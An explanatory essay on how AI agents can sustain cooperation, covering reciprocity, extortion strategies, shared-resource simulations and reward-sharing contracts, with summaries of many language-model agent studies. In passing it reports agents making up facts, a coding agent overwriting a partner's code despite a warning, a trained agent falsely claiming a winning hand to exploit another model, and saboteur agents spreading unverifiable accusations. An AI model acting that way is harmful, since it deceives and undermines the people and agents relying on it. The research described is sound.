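Studies of related problems disagree about whether more capable models are better at combining divided information. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different halves of a problem and had them agree on one answer. The weakest of the 11 models tested lost about half of the success they had when working alone with all the information, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. But *Consilience* (2026) reports that neither a model's size nor its general reasoning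 ability reliably predicted success in HiddenBench, a test by Li, Naito and Shirado in which groups of agents must combine private clues.

The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment had no private accounts, so they had nothing to gain by withholding information. They failed because they made up facts, didn't ask their partners for missing ones, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Some of the failures in Yadav and colleagues' game may also have been ordinary communication problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes similar problems among coding agents. Some left direct questions unanswered, and one acknowledged a partner's warning but then overwrote the partner's code.

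In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a team can lose even when all its members share one payoff. They took decisions from law, finance, medicine and software and identified the facts needed for each. Spreading these facts across a team, instead of giving them all to one model, lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models.

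Park and colleagues also found a drawback of sharing that Yadav and colleagues had deliberately excluded from their game. On 44 tax problems, Park's team gave some agents source documents that contained none of the necessary facts, and these agents, like the others, sent messages to the final decision-maker. When the team deleted only those agents' messages, the success rate rose from 21% to 69%. The sender may lose nothing by copying information, but the recipient still has to work out which parts matter. It is therefore safer to advise agents to send whatever another agent requests than to send everything to everyone.

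## Returning favours in repeated exchange

Unlike sharing information, lending computing time usually means that an agent gives something up. If the agent cares only about its own results, it will lend only when it expects something back. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal altruism, which means giving something up to help another who is likely to return the help later.

*The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) modelled how natural selection could favour helping others who may return the favour, by working against cheaters that accept help and don't return it. Its examples were warning cries in birds, favours among people, and cleaning partnerships, such as small fish eating parasites off larger ones. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) studied the same idea as a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players may play repeatedly. It drew partly on a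 computer tournament between strategies. Tit-for-tat won the tournament by cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move.

### When lending pays for itself

Suppose agents A and B are busy at different times of day, so each can lend the other an hour on its machine every day when that machine is nearly idle. With each loan, the lender finishes 1 task fewer (the cost c) and the borrower finishes 3 more (the benefit b). After each day, the arrangement continues for another day with probability w. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes this kind of exchange as the most basic model of reciprocity.

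If both agents lend every day, each gains b − c a day, and the arrangement lasts 1/(1 − w) days on average. Each agent therefore expects to gain:

(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w)

Now suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A never lends. A gets b on the first day and nothing after that. Lending is at least as good for A as refusing if:

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and cancelling b leaves wb ≥ c, or:

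w ≥ c/b

Each time A refuses, it saves the cost c today but loses the benefit b tomorrow if the exchange continues, which happens with probability w. The comparison is the same if A refuses once and then resumes lending, because it still saves c once and risks losing b once. No other pattern of refusals does better, so two agents that play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium whenever w is at least c/b.

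With c = 1 and b = 3, the probability w that the arrangement continues has to be at least one-third for A to lend. If w is 0.5, A expects 4 tasks from lending and 3 from refusing, so it lends. If w is 0.2, it expects 2.5 from lending, less than the 3 from refusing, so it refuses. If the hour is completely idle and A loses nothing by lending it, any chance of a return is enough.

Reciprocal altruism is then a special case of self-interest. Agent A's only goal is to finish its own tasks, yet it helps B every day, and together they finish 4 more tasks a day than if neither lent.

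Two agents that never lend are also in equilibrium, because an agent that starts lending to a partner who never lends loses c. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, found that reciprocal altruism may be stable once established but cannot by itself invade a population of non-cooperators. It can spread if reciprocators meet each other more often than they would by chance. With c = 1, b = 3 and w = 0.5, a reciprocator gains 4 from each partner like itself and loses 1 to each partner that never lends, so it has a net gain if more than a fifth of its partners are reciprocators. Someone who runs all the agents can avoid the problem by starting them all with tit-for-tat.

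### Help that self-interest misses

Suppose instead that lending costs 2 tasks and still brings the borrower 3, with w = 0.5. A self-interested agent would expect to gain 2 tasks in total by lending every day, but 3 by taking B's first hour and giving nothing back, so it refuses to lend. It would lend only if w were at least two-thirds. If both agents reason this way, neither lends and neither gains anything.

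An agent that values others' gains as much as its own does a favour whenever the recipient's gain, b, is greater than the helper's loss, c. Here each favour raises the total number of tasks finished by 1, so the agent helps. Two such agents each do one favour a day for an average of two days, so together they finish an average of 4 more tasks than two self-interested agents.

A self-interested agent misses every favour whose cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b, lies between w and 1. With w = 0.5, it helps only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. With w = 0.99, it helps in almost every case where the benefit exceeds the cost. A cooperatively motivated agent therefore loses little by following the reciprocator's rule in a long relationship, but a lot in a short one.

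Lending is harder to sustain when agents know which day is the last. On that day, a self-interested agent has nothing to gain by lending. Both agents can foresee this, so lending the day before won't bring a favour in return either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Learning agents don't necessarily reason this far. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reciprocate in games with a fixed number of rounds, and found no difference from games that ended at random.

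The rule also leaves out partners who can't repay. If B's machine is too small to be useful to A, B can't repay A for an hour, however much that hour would help B. Reputation can partly solve this problem, because A may lend to B to look like a good partner to C. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that gossip about one another. In its simulated market, sellers running DeepSeek's reasoning model produced high-quality goods 99% of the time, compared with only 13% for sellers running GPT-4o-mini, so reputation doesn't affect every model equally.

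Reciprocity is even harder to sustain in large groups. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) note that reciprocal altruism fails when interactions are too few or groups too large. In a pair, one agent can refuse to help the other without harming anyone else. But if twenty agents maintain a shared database and one stops contributing, another agent can't withhold its own work in response without also punishing the eighteen who did nothing wrong.

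The condition covers only what the two agents in the exchange gain and lose. For example, two sellers that reward each other for keeping prices high are returning favours at their buyers' expense.

### Mistakes and extortion

Tit-for-tat works badly when accidents happen. Suppose A means to lend but its message gets lost. B refuses the next day, A refuses the day after that, and they keep taking turns refusing. Only one of them lends each day, so with c = 1 and b = 3 the pair gains 2 tasks a day instead of 4.

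The usual remedy is to forgive some refusals at random. If B forgives each refusal with probability f, A saves c by refusing but loses b with probability w(1 − f). A still has a reason to lend as long as w(1 − f)b is at least c. In a long relationship, where w is close to 1, B can therefore forgive up to about 1 − c/b of refusals, or two-thirds in this example, without making it worthwhile for A to refuse.

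Some current language models forgive far less than that. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Two agents this strict would probably take a long time to recover from a lost message. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite of reciprocating, cooperating more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

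A partner can also exploit an agent that responds to incentives. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in a long Prisoner's Dilemma can force an unequal split on its partner. Take the payoffs from the first section: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. One of their extortion strategies cooperates with these probabilities:

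| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. Their total of 5.64 is close to the 6 that two cooperators would get. But if both agents extort, they each get 1, and a partner that refuses the unequal split can also bring both of them down to 1.

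### Paying to reward and punish

People sometimes help or punish others when they can expect no return. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore the hypothesis that human groups cooperate because many people are strong reciprocators, who punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when this leaves the punishers worse off than other members. They cite laboratory experiments and studies of small-scale societies. If they are right, the inequality w ≥ c/b explains only part of human cooperation, because strong reciprocators accept losses and get nothing in return.

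One reply is that such generosity could be a by-product of ordinary reciprocity. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used simulations to argue that generosity evolves when individuals can't be sure whether they will meet again. Suppose c = 1, b = 3 and the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the relationship continues with w = 0.9, lending is worth 20 and refusing is worth 3. If the two never meet again, lending is worth 2 and refusing is still worth 3. An agent should therefore lend if it sees a 6% chance or more that the relationship will last, so it will often help strangers it never sees again.

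Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, dispute this explanation. Using models and an experiment with people, they found that repeated interaction doesn't reliably support cooperation once the possible strategies include "ambiguous reciprocity", a class that models of reciprocal altruism usually omit. If so, repeated interaction is also a weak explanation for kindness to people one won't meet again.

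### Payoffs and motives

The inequality describes which behaviour benefits an agent, but not why any particular agent returns a favour. Trivers explained friendship, gratitude, sympathy and aspects of guilt as adaptations that regulate reciprocal altruism. On his account, a grateful person may return a favour without calculating anything, even though gratitude evolved because it tended to benefit those who felt it.

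Three software agents could likewise behave identically for a long time. One calculates whether wb exceeds c, another has learned a habit of returning favours, and a third tries to maximise the group's total and refuses cheats only to make them cooperate. Someone could tell them apart by announcing the last day. The first would stop lending, the second would probably carry on, and the third would lend whenever b exceeded c. The case with c = 2, b = 3 and w = 0.5 would also distinguish the first from the third.

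For a cooperatively motivated agent, then, reciprocity is a self-interested subgoal meant to increase the partner's future cooperation. Each time the agent refuses a favour that would give the partner more than the agent gives up, the group loses b − c. The refusal helps the group only if it leads the partner to cooperate more later.

### Learning to return favours

A group can fail to reach the best result even when all its agents reciprocate. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) simulated evolving populations in which different kinds of reciprocators competed in various games. He concluded that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperation. In some simulations, the agents raced towards what he called the "moral high ground". In others, their preferences changed in unstable cycles, or hierarchies formed as some cooperators exploited others.

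Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave learning agents a direct reward for returning favours. Each of these agents, which they call Reciprocators, keeps a running balance of how much its partner's actions have raised its own expected reward, minus how much its actions have raised the partner's. At each step, it earns a bonus:

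bonus = current balance × effect of its action on the partner's expected reward

With a balance of +2, an agent receives a bonus of 3 for an action that helps its partner by 1.5. With a balance of −2, the agent receives a penalty of 3 for the same action and a bonus of 3 for harming its partner by 1.5.

In Zhou, Hong and Kao's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each, close to the score for constant defection. When an ordinary learner was paired with a Reciprocator, the learner got −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. The paper also tested MFOS, a more powerful method that learns from many earlier training runs how to influence a learning opponent. Against an ordinary learner, MFOS got −0.65 and the learner −1.88, a lower combined score than the learner and Reciprocator had. Against a Reciprocator,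 MFOS gained only a small advantage, scoring −0.98 while the Reciprocator scored −1.06.

The method is flawed because it measures a partner's help against what the partner usually does, so help stops counting once it becomes predictable. In a version of the game where agents learned from sampled rounds, the bonus faded once the partner cooperated reliably, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more, which brought back the bonus and restarted the cycle. The method also required agents to see each other's rewards, which agents with different owners often can't do.

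Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed that requirement. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then estimates the partner's reward as what it would earn itself if the two swapped places. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile one by subtracting it. It starts with the cooperative policy and tracks how much less it gets from the partner's actions than it would from a cooperator's. When the shortfall passes a threshold, it switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then tries cooperating again.

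Morri and colleagues paired this switching agent with an ordinary learner in three repeated games. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives the highest reward, but hunting alone brings a loss. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The table shows total rewards per round.

| Game | Highest possible | Two ordinary learners | Always-cooperative agent and ordinary learner | Switching agent and ordinary learner |
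|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the always-cooperative agent got only 0.7 of the group's total of 4.4, and its partner got 3.7. The switching agent raised the total almost to the maximum because its partner learned to cooperate. An agent that aimed only to maximize the group's total would have done better here by retaliating.

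Retaliation was less useful in a game where agents pick apples and clean a river so that more apples grow. Agents can also zap each other, which puts the victim out of action for five rounds. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 for two cooperative agents playing together, but a partner that is out of action can't clean. The average total was 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the always-cooperative one, though five runs are too few to establish a difference this small.

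### When retaliation lowers the total

Piche and colleagues tested language models in a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide some coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and which agent has the higher value changes at random over time. The agents have to exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Their combined payoff is highest if they tell the truth and give all the coins to that agent.

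When each agent learned from its own reward alone, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy. Piche and colleagues then trained cooperators on the sum of both agents' rewards. They trained reciprocators with Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that benefit the partner when the agent has recently been doing well and discourages them when it has been doing badly. The table shows average rewards per round.

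| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Two reciprocators | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Reciprocator and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Reciprocator and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

A reciprocator protects itself against a greedy agent much better than a cooperator does, but the pair's total is lower (56.2 instead of 68.1). The greedy agents in this test had finished learning, so retaliation couldn't change their behaviour and only wasted coins. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed reciprocator, it learned to cooperate. An agent trained against the larger model GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit that model, sometimes by falsely claiming to have the winning hand.

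So a cooperatively motivated agent should retaliate when its partner can still learn from it, or when others are watching. If the partner will never change, helping it adds more to the total than retaliating does, unless the agent can put its resources to better use elsewhere. Among partners that already share the agent's goal, reciprocity only does harm. Two reciprocators got 17% less than two cooperators, and a reciprocator took more than its share from a cooperator, much as in Danielson's hierarchies.

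These reciprocators were also hard to train. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which accounts for some of the gap between reciprocators and cooperators. The successful runs all used Qwen 2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down.

### A marketplace of self-interested agents

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a larger test with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 utility point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. It bartered with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told every agent in its prompt that it had no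 obligation to cooperate and should maximise only its own utility.

Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds. After round 50 they added 4 agents that always defected, then another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The table shows the average utility that an honest agent accumulated.

| Rules | What they add | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes a trade if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
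| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Nothing beyond private and public messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims can pay 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
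| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The agents in Ng and Shen's baseline market completed 12,563 trades and still made a profit when almost half the population were defectors. The market didn't collapse, contrary to the view Ng and Shen begin from, that self-interested agents drift towards defection and trade collapses unless something constrains them.

The inequality may explain this. An agent that cheats on a one-unit trade saves about 1, the cost of producing another unit, but risks losing a partner who brings it 3 a trade, so it should deal honestly if it has at least a one-third chance of trading with that partner again. The baseline was already the kind of repeated game in which returning favours benefits an agent, because the agents had few neighbours and a full record of how each had behaved, and the prompt gave the round number but not which round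 would be the last.

With mediation, agents used the neutral program for 57.8% of trades, and honest agents never defected on one another in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using the mediator deterred cheating, but repeated dealings could explain the same result. They don't report a defection rate for the baseline, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The agents' honesty may also have come partly from the model's training, since a model told to be selfish won't necessarily calculate like a selfish agent.

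Mediation left agents with 29% more utility than in the baseline, even though they made a third fewer trades (8,330). With contracts they made only 2,717 trades, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra steps and the agents' reluctance to risk a penalty. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3%. The penalty of 6 is more than an agent would save by cheating on a small trade, so some breaches may have come from agents that promised goods they didn't have.

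The result for sanctions bears on strong reciprocity, because punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off and benefits everyone else. Ng and Shen say that the agents left punishment to others. That can't fully explain the result, because sanctions that nobody uses should barely change a market. Yet honest agents did far worse with sanctions than in the baseline even in the first 50 rounds (189 against 318), before the planted defectors had arrived. Perhaps they punished one another, or the extra option distracted them from trading.

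Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. Their later tests give some idea of how much results can vary. They replaced the simple defectors in the mediated market with language-model saboteurs and tried six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The first version raised honest agents' utility by 14%, and the most damaging one lowered it by 13.3%.

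In the most damaging version, the saboteurs wrote to honest agents about real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. An agent that returns favours has to judge what its partner has done for it, and the saboteurs could distort that judgement without altering any trade records.

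## A shared fishery, and contracts that change who gains

An agent that lends computing time can stop lending to a partner that gives nothing back. Withholding is harder when agents draw on a common stock, because anyone can take what one agent leaves behind. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents could manage a common stock. Most of the models tested used it up within a month or two.

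### Five agents and one lake

In one version of GovSim, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone took and can talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

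The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. Each agent then catches 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The 49 tons left grow to 98, so the group has to catch 2 tons less the next month to refill the lake. If all five share this cut equally, the agent that overfished gains 1 ton and loses only 0.4, while the group as a whole gains 1 ton and loses 2. An agent with the lake to itself would bear the whole loss, so it would not take the extra ton. With n agents, the one that overfishes loses only 2/n tons, so the incentive to overfish grows with the size of the group.

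An agent motivated to cooperate would count the full loss of 2 tons and take only 10, if it could work out what happens to the fish.

### How the models of 2024 fished

Piatti and colleagues explained the rules to the agents without encouraging restraint or greed. They ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Their main measure, the survival rate, is the share of runs in which the stock lasted all 12 months.

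| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average total per agent (120 is sustainable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

These models are now old, and each had only 15 runs, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The experiment is more useful for what it suggests about the causes of failure.

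When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable one. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has since used the game without any discussion, as a harder test of coordination.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, a kind of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. The groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units. But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, so they may have improved because they no longer had to calculate it, not because they thought about fairness.

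The models certainly struggled with the arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a harvest without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the fish stock last longer. Much of the overfishing probably came from poor foresight, which could also ruin a group of entirely cooperative agents.

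Adding a deliberately selfish agent did further damage. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent from 66.0 to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

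### Better reasoning and free-riding

Stronger reasoning has not reliably produced cooperation in later experiments, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that overuse a shared energy supply. This gives some reason to doubt that poor foresight caused most of the failures, since better reasoning might be expected to improve foresight and therefore cooperation.

In one of these experiments, from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. If all seven joined the same fund, each contributed token became 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor got back 0.23. The contributor therefore lost 0.77 tokens, while the group as a whole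 gained 0.6.

The agents also chose each round between a fund that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. They had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewards or punishments. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the punisher 1 and took 3 from the agent punished. Everyone would end a round with 52 tokens if all contributed fully and nobody punished, and with 40 if nobody contributed or punished. The table covers six of the nine models and settings tested. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

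| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That is correct in a single round, and contributing nothing is the standard game-theoretic choice for a self-interested agent. But nobody had told the agents what to aim for, so o1-mini adopted the goal of maximizing its own payoff by itself, much as o3's agents started to haggle in Yadav and colleagues' experiment.

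Punishment also seems to have reduced the agents' earnings. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini's agents contributed quite a lot but ended with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens in all, so they probably punished one another too much. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran this setting and o1-preview only once each, so these two results are weak evidence.

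By 2026, the contrast between the two kinds of model had disappeared in at least one set of tests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six recent models play four social dilemmas once each. All six defected throughout, whether or not they used extended reasoning. This shows that current models can usually recognise when defecting is to their advantage. It doesn't show that they are selfish by inclination, because they had been instructed to pursue selfish goals.

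Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways: letting the agents play repeatedly, see each other's past behaviour, hand their decision to a neutral program, or sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. Contracts and the neutral program worked best. Repetition was much less effective when agents kept changing partners. Even when the agents cooperated, they mostly cited self-interest, because cooperating could increase their own payoffs under the new rules.

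### Sharing rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A contract can give agents a reason to cooperate by giving each a share of the other's rewards. Suppose two agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. They first agree that each will keep a share s of what it earns and give the rest, 1 − s, to the other.

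If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets:

- 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating
- 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s by defecting

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5s, so s must be no more than 0.6.

If the other agent defects, an agent gets:

- 0s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 5s by cooperating
- 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1 by defecting

Cooperating is now at least as good if 5 − 5s ≥ 1, so s must be no more than 0.8.

Both conditions hold when s is at most 0.6. Each agent then does best by cooperating whatever the other does (at exactly 0.6, it is indifferent if the other cooperates). When both cooperate, their payments cancel out and each ends with 3, compared with 1 if both defect. A purely self-interested agent therefore has a reason to sign the contract and then to cooperate. Unlike tit-for-tat, the contract works even if the two agents will never meet again.

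If s is 0.5, each agent's account is half of the group's total, so an agent that maximises its own account also maximises the total. Agents that keep 0.6 behave the same way but share less.

A cooperative agent might also offer a one-sided contract to a selfish partner. Suppose it promises to cooperate and to give away two-thirds of whatever it earns. The partner gets 5 by defecting and 3 + 2 = 5 by cooperating, so a slightly larger share would persuade it to cooperate. The cooperative agent keeps only about 1, but the total rises from 5 to 6.

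### How much agents have to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure how far individual and group interests diverge by the largest share that agents can keep. They call this the symmetrical self-interest level when all agents share at the same rate. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and each agent can keep 75% because agents with less to gain from defecting need less of a stake in each other's success.

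The same calculation works for the lake. Suppose each of the five agents keeps a fraction s of its catch and divides the rest equally among the other four. An agent that takes an extra ton this month keeps only s tons of it. Next month every agent catches 0.4 tons less, so the one that overfished loses 0.4s tons from its own catch and 0.4(1 − s) tons from its shares of the others' catches, or 0.4 tons in all. It therefore leaves the extra ton in the lake if s is at most 0.4.

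| Situation | Most that each agent can keep |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 | 75% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 | 60% |
| Five agents tempted to take one extra ton of fish | 40% |
| Seven agents contributing to one public fund that grows by 60% | 23% |

Willis and colleagues show that equal sharing always works if each of n agents keeps only 1/n, because everyone then receives the same fraction of the total. But in a large group, each agent must then give away almost everything.

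Agents can often keep more by sharing only with those whose choices affect them. Willis and colleagues give the example of three agents in a ring, where each can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. If they share equally with everyone, each has to give away 40% of its reward before helping is worth as much as taking. If each shares only with the agent that can help it, 25% is enough, however many agents are in the ring. The helper then gives up the 0.75 it would have kept by taking, and receives a quarter of the 3 it provides, which is also 0.75. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements in other games using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits.

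The agents must share costs as well as income. Suppose an agent can earn 10 by doing a task that costs it 7, but has promised 40% of its income to others. It would keep only 6, less than the task costs, so it would refuse, and the group would miss a gain of 3. If it had promised 40% of its profit instead, it would keep 1.8 of the 3 and do the task.

Sharing only what agents contribute to a common pool can also discourage cooperation. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated agents that contributed to pools shared with their neighbours. When the neighbours divided each pool equally, cooperation fell to almost zero. An agent that contributed nothing still received an equal share and kept all its own resources. The contracts that Willis and colleagues propose avoid this problem because they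 cover everything an agent earns, including what it gains by defecting.

Dividing the pools in proportion to contributions kept about half the agents cooperating but led to great inequality, since agents with few resources had too little to contribute. Oin and colleagues then trained a central planner to vary the division, which brought cooperation close to 100% and more than halved the inequality. These gains came from a planner with a view of the whole network rather than from an agreement among the agents.

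### Learning to trade shares

Agents may be able to work out the right share themselves. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), two learning agents traded claims on each other's rewards while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −2, so the best total for the pair was −2.

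| Rule | Total reward the agents reached |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Agents always split all rewards equally | −2 |
| Agents choose in each round whether to share | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The option to share rewards each round had no effect. An agent that planned to defect could also refuse to share in the same move, and Kölle and colleagues point out that doing both was its best choice whatever the other agent did. When the agents traded shares instead, an agent couldn't take back a share it had sold unless its partner agreed to reverse the trade. This lasting commitment probably explains the different results.

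With 10% blocks, the agents cooperated steadily when each held about 40% of its own rewards and 60% of the other's, though by the calculation above they could have kept up to two-thirds of their own. With 50% blocks, they learned slowly and drifted towards mutual defection before they discovered cooperation.

Kölle and colleagues also tried the idea on a harder task, in which one agent has to clean a river so that apples will grow far away. Cleaning earns nothing by itself, and agents that didn't share rewards collected very little. Once the agents had a stake in each other's rewards, one could clean while the other picked.

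### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can write useful contracts themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, have to cross a board of 16 squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue and 2 green. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise.

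Of the 80 boards, 20 let both players finish alone, 20 require each player to get two chips from the other, and 40 let Red finish alone but not Blue. Wyse and colleagues told every agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. They also gave every agent each player's best route, so that the test would measure bargaining, not pathfinding.

In one form of the game, players swap chips on the spot. In another, they promise to pay for each other's later moves and can break the promise when the time comes. Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate before their first move:

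- **Tile contract as a program:** the players agree who will pay for which squares, and the game makes the payments automatically.
- **Tile contract in plain language:** the players reach the same kind of agreement, but another language model reads their conversation at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- **Points contract:** each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it finishes.

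The table shows averages across six models, each playing against a copy of itself. The joint score is a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Contract | Joint score with promises | Both finish with promises | Joint score with chip swaps | Both finish with chip swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 81% | 65% |
| Tile contract as a program | 89% | 79% | 84% | 71% |
| Tile contract in plain language | 75% | 57% | 73% | 53% |
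| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 82% | 66% |

The programmed tile contract helped most where players could break their promises. With ordinary chip swaps, where neither player has to trust the other, it raised the joint score by 3 points, barely more than the margin of error.

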